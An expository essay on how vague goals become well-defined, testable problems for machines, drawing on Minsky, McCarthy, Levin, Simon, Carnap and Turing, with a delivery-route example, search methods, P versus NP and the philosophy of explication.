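# Turning intuitive goals into well-defined problems before automating them

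## What is a well-defined problem?

In artificial intelligence and computer science, a problem is well-defined if there is a mechanical test that can confirm any correct solution. Most of what people want does not come with such a test. A company may want good delivery routes, and a hospital may want shorter queues without worse care, but neither goal includes a definition of success. Turning such a goal into a problem with a test is a separate task, and researchers have argued since the first years of AI about how much of it must be done before a machine can take over.

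Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, presented "Some Methods of Artificial Intelligence and Heuristic Programming" in November 1958 at a symposium in Teddington on the mechanisation of thought processes. In section 2, he said that problem solving begins by replacing intuitive requirements with reasonably well-defined technical questions, and that this may take most of the intellectual effort. At the very least, the solver needs a way to recognise a satisfactory solution. Without one, the solver must switch to a precise substitute problem and hope that solving it proves useful.

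Minsky's passage makes several claims, and one can accept some without the others. He claims that a solver must first replace intuitive requirements with well-defined problems. He also claims that this may take most of the effort, which is an empirical question. It is probably true of designing a school and false of a chess puzzle, which comes with a test for its solution. His minimum condition for a well-defined problem requires only a way to recognise a solution, not a way to find one. He promised very little about the substitute problems, and solving one may not help the person who had the original goal.

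### McCarthy's test

"Well-defined" already had a technical meaning among Minsky's colleagues. In *The Inversion of Functions Defined by Turing Machines*, written in 1952 and published in 1956, McCarthy called a problem well-defined if there is a test for proposed solutions. The test must confirm a correct solution in a finite number of steps. If the solution is wrong, the test may either reject it or run forever.

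McCarthy deliberately allowed tests that confirm any correct solution but may never reject a wrong one. Suppose the problem is to find an input on which a certain computer program eventually stops. The test is to run the program on a proposed input and wait. If the input is a solution, the program will stop, though it may take a century. If it isn't, the program runs forever, and waiting alone never reveals whether it was about to stop. The problem is still well-defined. McCarthy could allow such tests because the search he had in mind doesn't wait for one candidate's test to finish before trying others.

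The paper's title comes from a more mathematical version of the same idea. A Turing machine is a simple mathematical model of a computer, and McCarthy assumed that such a machine can carry out any test. If the machines are numbered, fₘ(n) is the output of machine m on input n, and it has no value if the machine never stops. A problem is then a pair of numbers, m and r, and solving it means inverting the function, that is, finding an n for which fₘ(n) = r. Checking an answer only requires computing the function. For example, if the machine multiplies two whole numbers larger than 1 and r is 8,051, checking the answer "83 and 97" takes one multiplication, but finding those numbers from 8,051 takes more work.

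*A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence* (McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues, 1955), which launched AI as a field, also uses the term, with a slightly different meaning. It calls a problem well-defined if one can test mechanically "whether or not a proposed answer is a valid answer". Under a strict reading, the test must also identify wrong answers. The problem of finding an input that makes a program stop would then not be well-defined in general, because no machine can tell, for every program and every input, whether the run will end. Perhaps the proposers were only being brief. The two definitions are equivalent for problems with a finite list of candidates, each of which takes finitely many steps to check.

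In *Commentary on "The inversion ..."*, McCarthy (1982) recalled that he wrote the paper to clarify what "problem" means and to look at methods that work backwards from the test and use no other knowledge. In 1952 he had spent most of his time on methods that do use knowledge of facts, but he could not make those ideas definite enough that summer, so he chose a more limited domain, which even then did not seem promising. The paper is thus an example of what Minsky described six years later, since McCarthy could not yet precisely state the problem he cared about and worked on one that he could. Minsky nevertheless adopted the definition in *Steps Toward Artificial Intelligence* (1961) for the problems he discussed, most of them from theorem proving and from games with exact rules for play and scoring.

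### Goal, criterion, problem, procedure

In a later paper, *Towards a Mathematical Science of Computation*, McCarthy complained that people often confuse problems with procedures. He defined a problem by the criterion for accepting a proposed solution, and a procedure as a way of arriving at one. "One can understand a problem completely without having any method of solution", he wrote. For example, mathematicians knew what a proof of Fermat's last theorem had to establish generations before anyone could produce one.

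Defining a problem separately from the procedure meant to solve it lets us check whether the procedure works. McCarthy most wanted a science of computation to provide proofs that particular procedures solve particular problems. Such a proof is informative only if someone can state the problem without mentioning the procedure. For example, if "the best route" means whatever route the routing software prints, the software is correct by definition.

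McCarthy's scheme starts with a criterion, so it leaves out the goal that comes before it, which is what someone wants, stated in their own ordinary words. One goal can lead to many criteria, each defining a different problem, and each problem may have many procedures for solving it or no known ones. Changing even one word of the criterion creates a new problem for the same goal, while changing only the procedure does not.

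### A delivery round of ten addresses

A dispatcher wants a good route for a van that leaves a depot, visits each of ten addresses once and returns. "Good" could mean short, quick in the morning traffic, early enough for the pharmacy on the list, or bearable for the driver. Most likely it means some mixture of these that the dispatcher has never had to spell out. Two people in the same office could disagree about a route without either being wrong, because the dispatcher has a goal but no criterion yet for judging routes.

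"A route under 100 km" is a criterion. A round trip through the depot and ten addresses has eleven legs. Say that for some proposed route they measure 12, 7, 9, 4, 11, 8, 6, 10, 5, 13 and 9 km. The sum is 94, so the route passes, and anyone with the same table of distances will reach the same verdict. (It passes even if the van gets to the pharmacy after closing time.)

"The shortest route" is just as precise. Given the table, some length is the smallest possible, and a route either has that length or does not. But whether the 94 km route is the shortest depends on the lengths of all the other routes, so adding up its legs again doesn't help. Eleven points allow 1,814,400 different round trips, according to XYZ Homework's *Math in Society*, which treats a route and its reverse as the same. A dispatcher with a map cannot go through them all, but a computer that examines a billion routes a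 second, the speed the textbook assumes, can do so in about two milliseconds.

With twenty points instead of eleven, there are more than 60 million billion routes, and the same computer needs almost two years to go through them. Checking whether a given route is under 100 km takes twenty additions instead of eleven. Both problems are well-defined in McCarthy's sense at any size, because the list of routes is always finite and a test that works through it must end. But someone who has stated a goal exactly may still not have a test that anyone can run in practice.

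A claim that a route is the shortest, however, is easy to disprove with a shorter one. If somebody produces a 91 km route, eleven additions confirm its length and show that the 94 km route is not the shortest. Complexity theory, the branch of computer science that studies how much work problems require, has an exact version of this asymmetry. Mathematicians call the search for the shortest round trip the travelling salesman problem. *Is Traveling Salesman NP-Complete?* (Fortnow, 2014) splits this problem into the dispatcher's two questions. The first is whether some route stays within a given length, and a "yes" has a short proof that a computer can check quickly, namely the route. The second is whether a given route is the shortest. A "no" has such a proof, namely a shorter route, but researchers do not believe that a "yes" has one in general.

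Finding a route under a given length and finding the shortest route are about equally hard. Someone with a fast method for the first could look for a route under 100 km, then under 50, then, if none exists, under 75, and keep narrowing the range until they reach the minimum. The two problems differ in how hard it is to check whether a given route is a solution.

A route can be proved shortest without measuring every alternative. The University of Waterloo's *Shortest-possible walking tour to 81,998 bars in South Korea* presents a round trip and a proof that no ordering of the stops is quicker. There are roughly 2 followed by 367,308 zeros possible tours, too many to check one by one. A tour either uses a link between two bars or does not, but the mathematicians let each link take any fraction from 0 to 1 and require the fractions at each bar to add up to two (one link in, one link out). Every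 real tour obeys this rule, so no tour can be quicker than the smallest total time the rule permits. The mathematicians raise this lower bound by adding more rules that every real tour obeys, and by splitting the tours into those that use a certain link and those that do not. Once the bound equals the time of a known tour, that tour is optimal.

Finding the best tour can take much less time than proving that it is the best. According to the University of Waterloo's *korea81998 Computation*, Keld Helsgaun, a specialist in finding good tours, received the table of walking times on 10 December 2024 and had a first tour within the hour. The next day he had one that takes 15,386,177 seconds, or about 178 days, to walk. It was the best possible, but the team confirmed this only about two months later, and the whole computation used roughly 44 years of processor time. The Waterloo mathematicians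 consider the problem solved only when they know that no better tour exists. Even then, the guarantee is relative to the table, whose walking times are estimates from routing software, so a pedestrian might find a quicker route.

### Worthwhile problems that fail the definition

Suppose the dispatcher cannot say what a good route is but can always say which of two routes is better. That ability is useful, but Minsky pointed out in 1961 that a device that picks the better of any two attempts cannot by itself make a problem well-defined, because it sets no goal. If its preferences are consistent (whenever A beats B and B beats C, A also beats C), we can at least speak of progress and tell a machine to do the best it can within a time limit. The machine then stops when time runs out, without having established that its route is good enough.

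McCarthy had reached a similar conclusion in Remark 6, at the end of the 1956 paper: "Not every worthwhile problem is well-defined in the sense of this paper." His example is a problem that has more or less satisfactory answers but no way of deciding whether a given answer can be improved in a reasonable time.

McCarthy's sentence does not make it quite clear whether the improving or the deciding must take a reasonable time. If it is the deciding, his remark is stricter than the definition, which requires only a finite number of steps, and those could take longer than the age of the universe. The tour of the Korean bars would then satisfy the definition but might not satisfy the remark, depending on whether three months of computing counts as reasonable and how good the methods of proof are at the time. Herbert Simon, another founder of the field, later doubted that the definition draws a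 firm line between well-defined problems and others at all.

The dispatcher's original request is not a well-defined problem on either reading. Some rounds are plainly better than others, but there may always be a better one, and nobody in the office can say when to stop looking. McCarthy still called such problems worthwhile.

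## Why must an automated solver be able to recognise a solution?

Minsky's minimum condition was that a solver can recognise a satisfactory solution. Plato raised the difficulty behind this condition in *Meno*, a dialogue from the fourth century BC. Socrates admits that he has no idea what virtue is and offers to look for it with Meno. Meno asks how Socrates can look for something he knows nothing about. He then asks, if Socrates does come across it, "how will you know it is the thing you did not know?" (W. R. M. Lamb's translation, 1924).

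Socrates restates this as a dilemma in which people cannot inquire into what they know, because they don't need to, or into what they don't know, because they don't know what to inquire about. His version covers only how a search could begin, while Meno also asked how one could end. Socrates then suggests that the soul knew everything before birth, and that what we call learning is recollection.

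The chemist turned philosopher Michael Polanyi took up the dilemma in *The Tacit Dimension* in the 1960s. People do solve problems, so he concluded that they must know something about what they are looking for that they cannot put into words. In 1974 the philosopher Michael Bradie used an example to attack Polanyi's premise that "if you know what you are looking for, there is no problem". Simon (1976), in *Discussion: The Meno Paradox*, agreed with Bradie but thought he had not explained how the example works or why the premise is generally false.

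Simon's explanation rests on the difference between testing and finding. People know what they are looking for if they can recognise it when tested, but they still have a problem if they cannot immediately produce something that passes the test. For example, a cyclist who has forgotten the code to a four-digit lock can try every code from 0000 upwards, pulling at the lock to test each one. This will open the lock within 10,000 tries, even if the cyclist has no knowledge of the code, tacit or otherwise.

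This deals with Polanyi's premise, but it helps Socrates less. Neither he nor Meno has a test that would confirm a definition of virtue, though they can reject one. When Meno proposes that virtue is the power to govern people, Socrates asks whether that could be the virtue of a child or a slave, and the definition fails. McCarthy's tests, by contrast, must confirm every correct solution but may never reject a wrong one. Someone who can only reject candidates can shorten the list, but if the list is endless, they will never have grounds to stop searching.

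People often don't need to state their test, because they can look at each candidate and decide. This stops working when a machine produces more candidates than a person can look at. The dispatcher would need 210 days without sleep to spend ten seconds on each of the 1,814,400 round trips that a computer goes through in milliseconds. Unless someone gives the computer a test it can apply by itself, most of the routes will go unexamined.

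### Searching with nothing but a test

McCarthy showed in his 1956 paper how little else a machine needs. He wanted a machine that takes the pair of numbers describing a problem, m and r, and computes an answer g(m, r) such that

fₘ(g(m, r)) = r.

fₘ is again the output of machine m, so if m is the multiplying machine and r is 8,051, g(m, r) is the pair 83 and 97, coded as a single number.

The obvious method is to number the candidates, run m on each in turn and stop when the output is r. But m may run forever on some candidate, and the search would then never get to the next one. McCarthy avoided this by limiting the number of steps. The machine asks what m produces on candidate n within k steps, and it works through all the combinations of n and k in some order. One such order proceeds in rounds. In round 1 the machine runs candidate 1 for one step, in round 2 it runs candidates 1 and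 2 for two steps each, and so on. Suppose that r is 7 and that m never stops on candidates 1 and 3:

| Candidate | Round 1 (1 step) | Round 2 (2 steps) | Round 3 (3 steps) | Round 4 (4 steps) | Round 5 (5 steps) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | no output | no output | no output | no output | no output |
| 2 | | no output | output 5: wrong | output 5: wrong | output 5: wrong |
| 3 | | | no output | no output | no output |
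| 4 | | | | no output | output 7: solved |

The search wastes some time on candidates 1 and 3 in every round, but they cannot stop it from testing the others. In general, if candidate n is a solution and m needs k steps to confirm it, the search succeeds by round n or round k, whichever comes later. The method therefore finds a solution whenever one exists, however long the test takes.

This guarantee doesn't cover problems that have no solution. On those, the machine, in McCarthy's words, "will never know enough to give up". Even after a billion rounds without success, the solution may still be a later candidate, or an early one that needs more steps. McCarthy points to a proof that no machine, however cleverly designed, can always stop and report that a problem has no solution when it has none.

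A famous example is Goldbach's conjecture, from 1742, that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. A counterexample would be easy to recognise, because a computer can try every pair of smaller primes for any given even number. Computers have searched past 4 × 10¹⁸ without finding one. If the conjecture is true, this search will run forever without proving it. A search of a finite list, however, can establish that there is no solution. If a computer has measured all 1,814,400 round trips and found none under 60 km, it has shown that the dispatcher's request can't be met.

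### The price of trying everything

A blind search will eventually solve any well-defined problem that has a solution, which is why Minsky wrote in 1961 that "in one sense all such problems are trivial", but the search can be impractically slow. Suppose the solution is candidate 1,000, the test takes a million steps to confirm it, and a computer performs a billion steps a second. Testing this one candidate takes a thousandth of a second. The search in rounds could take more than ten years to confirm it, because every round restarts all the earlier candidates and many later ones. If the computer instead continues each calculation from where it stopped, the search takes about 17 minutes, still a million times longer than the test.

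McCarthy called his own procedure "extremely inefficient" and compared it to looking for a proof of a conjecture by checking all possible English essays in some order. According to Minsky, searching all the paths through checkers involves some 10⁴⁰ move choices, and searching all those through chess involves about 10¹²⁰. A computer that examines a billion choices a second would need some 3 × 10²³ years for checkers. For chess, he wrote, even a computer made of all the particles in our galaxy, working in parallel at the frequency of hard cosmic rays, would take impossibly long.

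These figures apply to one way of searching, and a better way can take far fewer steps. Many sequences of moves lead to the same position, and checkers has only about 5 × 10²⁰ positions. In 2007 Jonathan Schaeffer's group at the University of Alberta announced a proof that perfect play by both sides ends in a draw. Faster machines helped, but none went through 10⁴⁰ move choices. This fits the view of Minsky, who doubted that better hardware alone would be enough and wanted programs to use whatever their designers know in advance.

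A solver can use such knowledge by moving part of the test into the generator. McCarthy remarked that a property of solutions is useful mainly when it lets the machine list only the things that have it. Suppose the van must visit the pharmacy first. Because direction now matters, it could visit the ten addresses in 3,628,800 orders. A computer could generate all of them and reject those that begin elsewhere. It could instead fix the pharmacy in first place and generate only the 362,880 orders of the other nine, which is a tenth of the work and produces no orders with the wrong starting address.

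How much such knowledge helps depends on the problem, and McCarthy found it surprisingly hard to say what makes one solver more efficient than another overall. A machine that always guesses the same number is very fast on problems with that answer, so no machine can be as fast as every other machine on every problem. But he saw a way to combine speed with the guarantee of finding a solution if there is one. The machine can use any fast but unreliable method, test its conclusions, and spend a small fraction of its time trying the whole numbers in order. It loses little speed this way, but the method works only because the machine can test whether an answer is correct.

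### Signals of partial success

McCarthy's main complaint about his blind procedures was that they "have no concept of partial success". Simon illustrated the value of such a concept in 1962 with a safe that has ten dials, each with a hundred settings. A burglar who can only try the door would have to go through half of the 100¹⁰ combinations on average, which is 50 billion billion. If the safe is faulty and each dial clicks when it reaches its correct setting, the burglar can set the dials one at a time and needs about 500 trials. The test in both cases is whether the door opens, but the faulty safe also gives information about combinations that fail it.

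Minsky argued that to use such information, a machine must know not only which of two attempts is better but also which untried candidates resemble the good ones, a relation he called a heuristic connection. A machine that ranks its attempts but picks new ones at random does no better than exhaustive search. In the van's case, one could treat two routes as neighbours if swapping two stops turns one into the other. A computer can then start from a tolerable route, try the swaps and keep any that shorten it.

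When the candidates are settings of a device and the score changes smoothly with them, this becomes hill-climbing. The machine changes each setting slightly, measures the effect on the score, moves in the direction of the steepest rise, and repeats until it finds no improvement. Minsky thought its great virtue was that the effort of finding the direction grows only in proportion to the number of settings. If each setting has ten possible values, going from ten settings to twenty increases the combinations in an exhaustive search from 10¹⁰ to 10²⁰, but increases the hill-climber's small experiments per move only from about ten to about twenty.

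Hill-climbing accepts only improvements, so it can get stuck on a route that no swap of two stops would shorten, even though a quite different route is shorter. Minsky thought that in really difficult problems, finding any significant peak at all is usually harder than dealing with these false peaks, which people often took to be the chief obstacle. In such problems, a small change usually makes either no difference to the score or a very large one. He compared the resulting landscape to mesas, or flat-topped hills, on which a climber taking small steps wanders without learning anything. A safe that works properly is an extreme case, since every wrong combination leaves the door shut, however close it is to the right one.

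McCarthy suggested another source of partial success that doesn't require changing the problem. Before spending much time on a method, the searcher can test it on simpler problems known to have simple solutions. This gives the searcher some information about the method even when the hard problem gives no signal.

### Levin's universal search

A machine could also search through possible programs rather than possible answers, running each program on the problem's data and testing its output. McCarthy had proposed this too, arguing plausibly that a search should take the given data into account. In 1973 Leonid Levin, a mathematician in Moscow, published a two-page paper that included a version of this search with a guarantee about its speed.

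The search gives short programs more time than long ones. Each program is a string of zeros and ones, and one of length l gets 1/2ˡ of the computer's time. These shares never add up to more than the whole, provided the programs are coded so that none is the beginning of another. The search can run in phases. In phase i, the computer runs every program of length l up to i from the beginning for 2ⁱ⁻ˡ steps and tests any output. The phase takes at most 2ⁱ steps.

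Suppose some program of length l solves the problem in t steps, including the time for the test. This program isn't identified in advance, but in some phase it will get at least t steps. All the phases up to then take fewer than 4 × 2ˡ × t steps in total. If the program is 20 bits long and needs 1,000 steps, it gets 1,024 steps in phase 30. By the end of that phase, the computer has performed at most about two billion steps, which takes about two seconds at a billion steps a second.

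The factor 4 × 2ˡ depends only on the length of the program, so it is the same for ten addresses as for ten thousand. As the problems get larger, Levin's search therefore slows down no faster than the best program for them, even if nobody has written that program. In this sense, nobody can improve on Levin's search by more than a constant factor.

That constant makes the method useless for most purposes. An 80-bit program is as long as ten typed characters, and if it solves the problem in 1,000 steps, the same computer may need 78 billion years to find it, more than five times the age of the universe. Programs for planning routes are at least thousands of characters long, and each additional character multiplies the constant by 256. The designer can shorten the wait by giving larger shares to programs that seem promising, but this again relies on the designer's knowledge of the problem.

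Levin's guarantee also depends on the test more than anything before it. Nearly all the programs print nonsense or nothing, and the search uses no knowledge of what any of them does, so only the test can pick out the useful one. Because t includes the time for testing, a slow test slows the whole search. The bound doesn't help someone who wants the shortest route but has no quick way to confirm that a route is the shortest.

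### A fast test does not give a fast solution

A good test for solutions does not guarantee that a machine can find one. Keles, in a blog post on the limits of verifiability, reports that more and more people think AI models will get better at a task the more verifiable it is. The AI researcher Jason Wei has called a version of this "verifier's law". Keles writes that, taken to the limit, this would mean that models can completely solve any task with a perfect test. His counterexample is factoring, which means finding the prime numbers whose product is a given number. Anyone can check a proposed answer by multiplying the factors, and computers can quickly confirm that they are prime. But finding the factors of a large number is so hard that much of the world's encryption relies on that difficulty.

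Keles attributes the difficulty to having no information about how wrong an answer is. In factoring 8,051, for example, the guess 70 × 115 gives 8,050, which is off by only 1, but neither number is a factor. The guess 83 × 96 is off by 83, but 83 is a factor. A hill-climbing algorithm that tried to bring the product closer to 8,051 would choose the first guess, which is worse. In chess or programming, by contrast, comparing two attempts can show which moves or changes helped. Keles concludes that models need verifiable progress as well as a verifiable result.

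But he goes too far when he writes that scientists have found essentially nothing better than brute force. Trying the primes in order as divisors of 8,051 reaches 83 on the 23rd attempt. In the seventeenth century Pierre de Fermat used a different method, which looks for a square that exceeds the number by another square. The first square above 8,051 is 90², or 8,100, and it exceeds 8,051 by 49, which is 7². So 8,051 = 90² − 7² = (90 − 7) × (90 + 7) = 83 × 97, and the method succeeds on the first try. It is this quick only when the two factors are close together, but the best modern methods develop the same idea. In 2020 an international team used one of them to factor a 250-digit number in about 2,700 years of processor time. Each factor has 125 digits, so trying divisors one by one would have been hopeless. All this progress came from number theory, which provides information about factors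 that the test does not contain, rather than from looking at how badly wrong guesses failed.

Nobody knows whether such a shortcut exists for every problem with a fast test. This is P versus NP, one of the great open questions of mathematics. P is the class of yes-or-no questions that a computer can settle in a time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's size, such as its square or cube. NP is the class of yes-or-no questions for which every "yes" has a proof that a computer can check within such a time. "Is there a route under 100 km?" belongs to NP, because the route itself is the proof. Every question in P is also in NP. Most researchers believe that some questions in NP are not in P, and that some answers are therefore much easier to check than to find, but nobody has proved this.

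If P equals NP, factoring is easy in the theoretical sense that the time it takes grows at a moderate rate as the numbers get longer. Factoring might be easy even if P and NP differ, since researchers do not think it is among the hardest problems in NP. If P equals NP, some program finds checkable solutions in time that grows at a moderate rate, and Levin's search, which runs all programs, does so too whenever a solution exists. We would then already have a method that is fast in the theoretical sense, but its constant factor would be too large for practical use.

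In *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, Aaronson argues that how efficiently something can be computed matters philosophically as well as practically. I think Simon's reply to the Meno paradox supports this view. A person with a 250-digit number, a multiplication table and unlimited patience can recognise the number's factors and has a way of generating candidates that will eventually reach them. As Simon said, this is enough to make the search coherent, but it gives no reason to expect the search to end within the life of the sun.

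### Solvers that seem to do without a test

So far a test has been necessary but rarely enough. Some solvers, however, appear to get by without one.

A program that solves simple equations such as 7x + 3 = 4x + 18 can be right without checking its answers. It subtracts 4x and 3 from both sides to get 3x = 15, divides by 3, and prints 5. It doesn't need to put 5 back into the equation to see whether both sides come to 38, because each step leaves the solutions unchanged. Anyone who has proved this once knows that the program is right for every equation to which the steps apply. Proving it requires a definition of a correct answer, so a mathematician recognises the solutions for all cases together, before the program runs.

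A proof that a method is correct covers only what its author considered. In 2006 the software engineer Joshua Bloch reported that the standard Java program for finding an item in a sorted list failed on lists of more than about a billion items. The program followed a method that Jon Bentley had proved correct in a well-known book on programming. The proof did not account for the largest value a computer's whole numbers can hold, which the sum of two positions in a very long list can exceed. A quick test of the output can catch mistakes like this, which is a reason to keep one even where a proof exists.

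Imitation is a more serious exception. A company could train a model on ten years of routes that experienced dispatchers chose, and the model might then propose good routes even though nobody in the company has ever said what makes a route good. Language models learn to write acceptable letters in much the same way. Training does include a test, since the computer adjusts the model until its output closely matches the examples, but this test measures resemblance to past choices, and the dispatchers had to recognise good routes themselves when they made those choices.

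This means that a machine can produce a solution without anyone having a criterion for solutions, and the claim that it cannot is false. Imitation does have a limit, though. If the model proposes a route that no dispatcher would have chosen, the examples cannot show whether it is a mistake or an improvement. The model may even be better than every dispatcher it learned from, because their individual mistakes tend to cancel out. To find that out, someone has to compare the routes by some other standard, such as time on the road or the dispatchers' own opinion on seeing them side by side. (People can also train a second model to judge, which amounts to making a test out of examples.)

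Natural selection has produced eyes and wings without a test or anybody who wants a result. Individuals vary, some leave more offspring than others, and offspring resemble their parents, so variations that help with reproduction become common. In Minsky's terms, differences in reproduction act as a comparator, and inheritance provides the heuristic connection because new attempts stay close to ones that did well. But the process has no goal, and the search doesn't end when an eye is good enough. Biologists are the ones who describe the eye as a solution to the problem of seeing.

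Natural selection can produce useful structures without a search that tests for them, but it is less useful to someone who wants a particular thing. Farmers who want wheat with a higher yield measure the yield and sow seed from the best plants, which adds the criterion that natural selection lacks. Engineers who use programs modelled on evolution also add a criterion when they write the function that scores each design.

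When a search is for something in particular and the way of generating candidates doesn't guarantee success, something must tell successes from failures before anyone can rely on the result. A person can do this instead of the machine if there is little enough output to examine. The test doesn't have to reject every wrong candidate in finite time or show how close a failure came, though a search without these advantages may take hopelessly long. Without any way to recognise a solution, a machine can still produce one. A computer that prints every round trip through the ten addresses will have printed a good one, but the dispatcher still has to find it among 1,814,400 trips.

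## How is a vague goal replaced by a precise problem?

Before a machine can look for good routes, somebody has to replace "good" with something the machine can test. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap called this kind of replacement explication in *Logical Foundations of Probability* (1950). A concept that is too vague for some purpose is replaced with a more exact one that can be used in its place. Carnap wrote about single concepts rather than goals, but a goal is often vague because a single word in it, such as "good" or "secret", is vague.

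### Carnap's four requirements

*Explication as a Method of Conceptual Re-engineering* (Brun, 2015) divides the replacement of a vague concept with a precise one into two steps. The first is to clarify the old concept in ordinary words, with examples of what it does and doesn't cover. The second is to state explicit rules for using the new concept.

Clarifying a word matters because it may cover more than one concept. When scientists say that data confirm a theory, they may mean that the data make it likely, or only that the data make it more likely than before. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methodology* explains, Carnap gave each meaning its own formula. Evidence E makes a hypothesis H likely if P(H | E), the probability of H given E, is above some threshold, say 0.9. It adds support for H if P(H | E) is greater than P(H), the probability of H without that evidence. A medical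 test that raises the probability of a rare disease from 0.1% to 5% adds support for the disease without making it likely. Confusing the two meanings can lead to an apparently sound proof that every statement confirms every other. Carnap admitted in 1962 that he had not always distinguished them.

Carnap's four requirements for the new concept are similarity, exactness, fruitfulness and simplicity. Temperature, his example of a replacement for "warmer", meets all four. Things that feel warmer usually have a higher temperature, so people can use the new concept in most cases where they used the old one. They can apply it by exact rules, using thermometers. Temperature is fruitful because it appears in general laws, such as the one relating the temperature of a gas to its pressure and volume. These laws are also simple, though Carnap considered simplicity only when the other requirements left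 a choice.

All four are matters of degree, and the new concept may even exclude clear cases of the old one. The everyday concept of a fish used to include whales. Zoologists replaced it with something like "cold-blooded aquatic vertebrate", which excludes them. They did so because they could make more general statements about the remaining animals, though a fishmonger can still use the old concept.

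Carnap thought that because the old concept is inexact, no replacement is right or wrong, only more or less satisfactory (Schroeder and Preston, 2019, *Explication, description and enlightenment*). The dispatcher's "a route under 100 km" is exact and simple but not very similar to "a good route". It accepts a route that reaches the pharmacy after closing time, which doesn't serve the goal (a false acceptance), and rejects a pleasant 101 km route that everyone in the office would prefer (a false rejection). Adding a deadline for the pharmacy brings the criterion closer to the goal but makes it less simple, and neither version is the true definition of a good route.

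### Does a replacement change the subject?

In 1963, the Oxford philosopher P. F. Strawson objected that explication changes the subject instead of solving the problem. He had in mind philosophers who are puzzled by an everyday concept and offer a scientific one in its place. He compared this to giving a physiology textbook to someone who says with a sigh that he wishes he understood the human heart.

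*On Strawson's Critique of Explication as a Method in Philosophy* (Pinder, 2018) reconstructs Strawson's objection with the example of a plate that feels warm to Jessica and cold to Luke. Nothing can be both warm and cold, and there seems to be no reason to say that only one of them is wrong, so it seems to follow that the plate is really neither. If we speak only of temperature, the puzzle disappears, because a thermometer can show that someone has misjudged the plate's temperature. But we still don't know which step in the argument about warmth was mistaken, or why it looked sound.

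Carnap replied that ordinary language is like a pocketknife, useful for a hundred purposes but too crude for some. Nobody would accuse a bacteriologist who cuts thin slices with a special instrument of evading the problem of how to use a pocketknife. The philosopher Patrick Maher later noted that the comparison is flawed, because the bacteriologist was never trying to learn how to use a pocketknife, whereas Strawson's philosopher is like somebody who is.

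Someone who wants a machine to achieve a goal is usually in the bacteriologist's position. The dispatcher, for example, wants parcels to arrive and doesn't mind if "good" remains obscure. Strawson's objection is much weaker in such cases, but part of it still applies. He argued that an exact concept helps with an old problem only if someone explains how the two are connected, and that this explanation has to use the old, inexact concept. Similarly, the dispatcher can't calculate from the table of distances whether "under 100 km" captures what the office wanted.

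Maher gave another defence of explication. If we can't tell whether an ordinary sentence is true, we can replace its vague concepts with exact ones, prove or disprove the new sentence, and then see whether the argument carries over to the original. Schroeder and Preston object that a proof about the new concept doesn't help with the original question if the two concepts differ a lot, and isn't needed if they differ very little, because we could have argued about the old concept directly. Pinder thinks such arguments can still play an essential part, as long as we keep the old concept alongside the new one and compare them.

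Philosophers have recently looked for something that stays the same when a concept changes. Belleri's *‘You’re changing the subject’* examines three proposals: the topic of conversation, the concept's function, and the thing in the world that the concept refers to. She finds that each leads to a standoff. For example, one person may say that the concept of marriage still has the function of classifying unions with certain commitments, so the subject is the same as in the 1950s. Another may describe the function more narrowly, as classifying such unions within the norms of their time, and conclude that the subject has changed. Both descriptions are legitimate. Belleri therefore thinks that we may dismiss current forms of the objection that changing a concept changes the subject, while remembering that people who use the old and new concepts may misunderstand each other.

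*Verbal disputes and topic continuity* (2020) accepts that the topic may change and proposes that we should aim to change topics for the better. *The Old Problem Problem* (2026) raises and responds to a deeper worry that the original problem may remain unsolved even if the subject stays the same. This worry matters most to someone with a practical goal. For example, a program that minimises distance is still about delivery routes, but the van may arrive when the pharmacy is shut.

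### Two replacements by Turing

Alan Turing famously replaced a vague goal with a precise problem twice, and the first case is hard to reconcile with Schroeder and Preston's dilemma. In 1928 David Hilbert and Wilhelm Ackermann asked for a procedure that decides whether any given formula of first-order logic is valid, meaning true under every interpretation. First-order logic is the standard formal language for reasoning with words such as "all", "some" and "not". The procedure had to be effective, which means a person could follow it step by step without insight, as in long division.

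Mathematicians managed for centuries without a definition of an effective procedure, because they could show that a task had one by producing a procedure that everybody recognised. Proving that a task has no effective procedure requires an exact definition, since the proof must cover all procedures, including those nobody has thought of.

In *On Computable Numbers* (1936), Turing replaced the vague question of what an effective procedure can do with the precise question of what a simple machine with a tape can do. He got there by analysing a clerk who calculates on squared paper. The clerk can tell apart only finitely many symbols and has only finitely many states of mind. At each moment the clerk looks at a few squares, and the symbols there and the current state of mind determine what to write and where to look next. The machine can imitate each of these steps.

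He could then prove that there are questions no procedure can answer. In a modern version of the argument, suppose that a machine H can correctly predict whether any given machine will eventually stop when it receives its own description as input. We can use H to build a machine D that takes a machine's description and runs forever if H predicts that the machine will stop on that description, and stops otherwise. When D receives its own description, it stops if H predicts that it won't, and runs forever if H predicts that it will. H is wrong either way, so H cannot exist.

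Turing's own version of the problem was whether a machine ever prints a certain symbol. He showed how to write, for each machine, a logical formula that is valid exactly when the machine prints that symbol. Hilbert and Ackermann had asked for a procedure that decides whether any given formula is valid. Such a procedure can't exist, because it could also decide whether any given machine prints the symbol, which is impossible.

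Turing's concept differed enough from the old one to allow a new proof, but the proof still answered the original question because mathematicians accepted that any effective procedure could run on one of his machines. Alonzo Church had reached the same result slightly earlier with a very different definition, and Turing showed that the two definitions cover the same functions. This agreement and the analysis of the clerk are the main evidence that Turing's machines match the informal concept of an effective procedure, though some logicians have also tried to prove the match by squeezing the informal concept between two exact ones.

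In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), Turing replaced the question "Can machines think?", which he called "too meaningless to deserve discussion", with a game. In the original game, an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman in another room and tries to work out which is which. The man tries to mislead the interrogator, and the woman tries to help. Turing asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often if a machine took the man's place.

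The game is much more definite than the question, but it has not brought the same agreement. Turing raised the objection that a machine might do something that deserves to be called thinking and still fail to pass for a human, a false rejection. He thought this objection very strong, but said it need not trouble us if some machine does play the game well. Critics have worried more about false acceptance. In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that looks up every reply in an enormous list of sensible conversations prepared beforehand. In his view the machine would be no more intelligent than a toaster, yet it would pass a test of fixed length.

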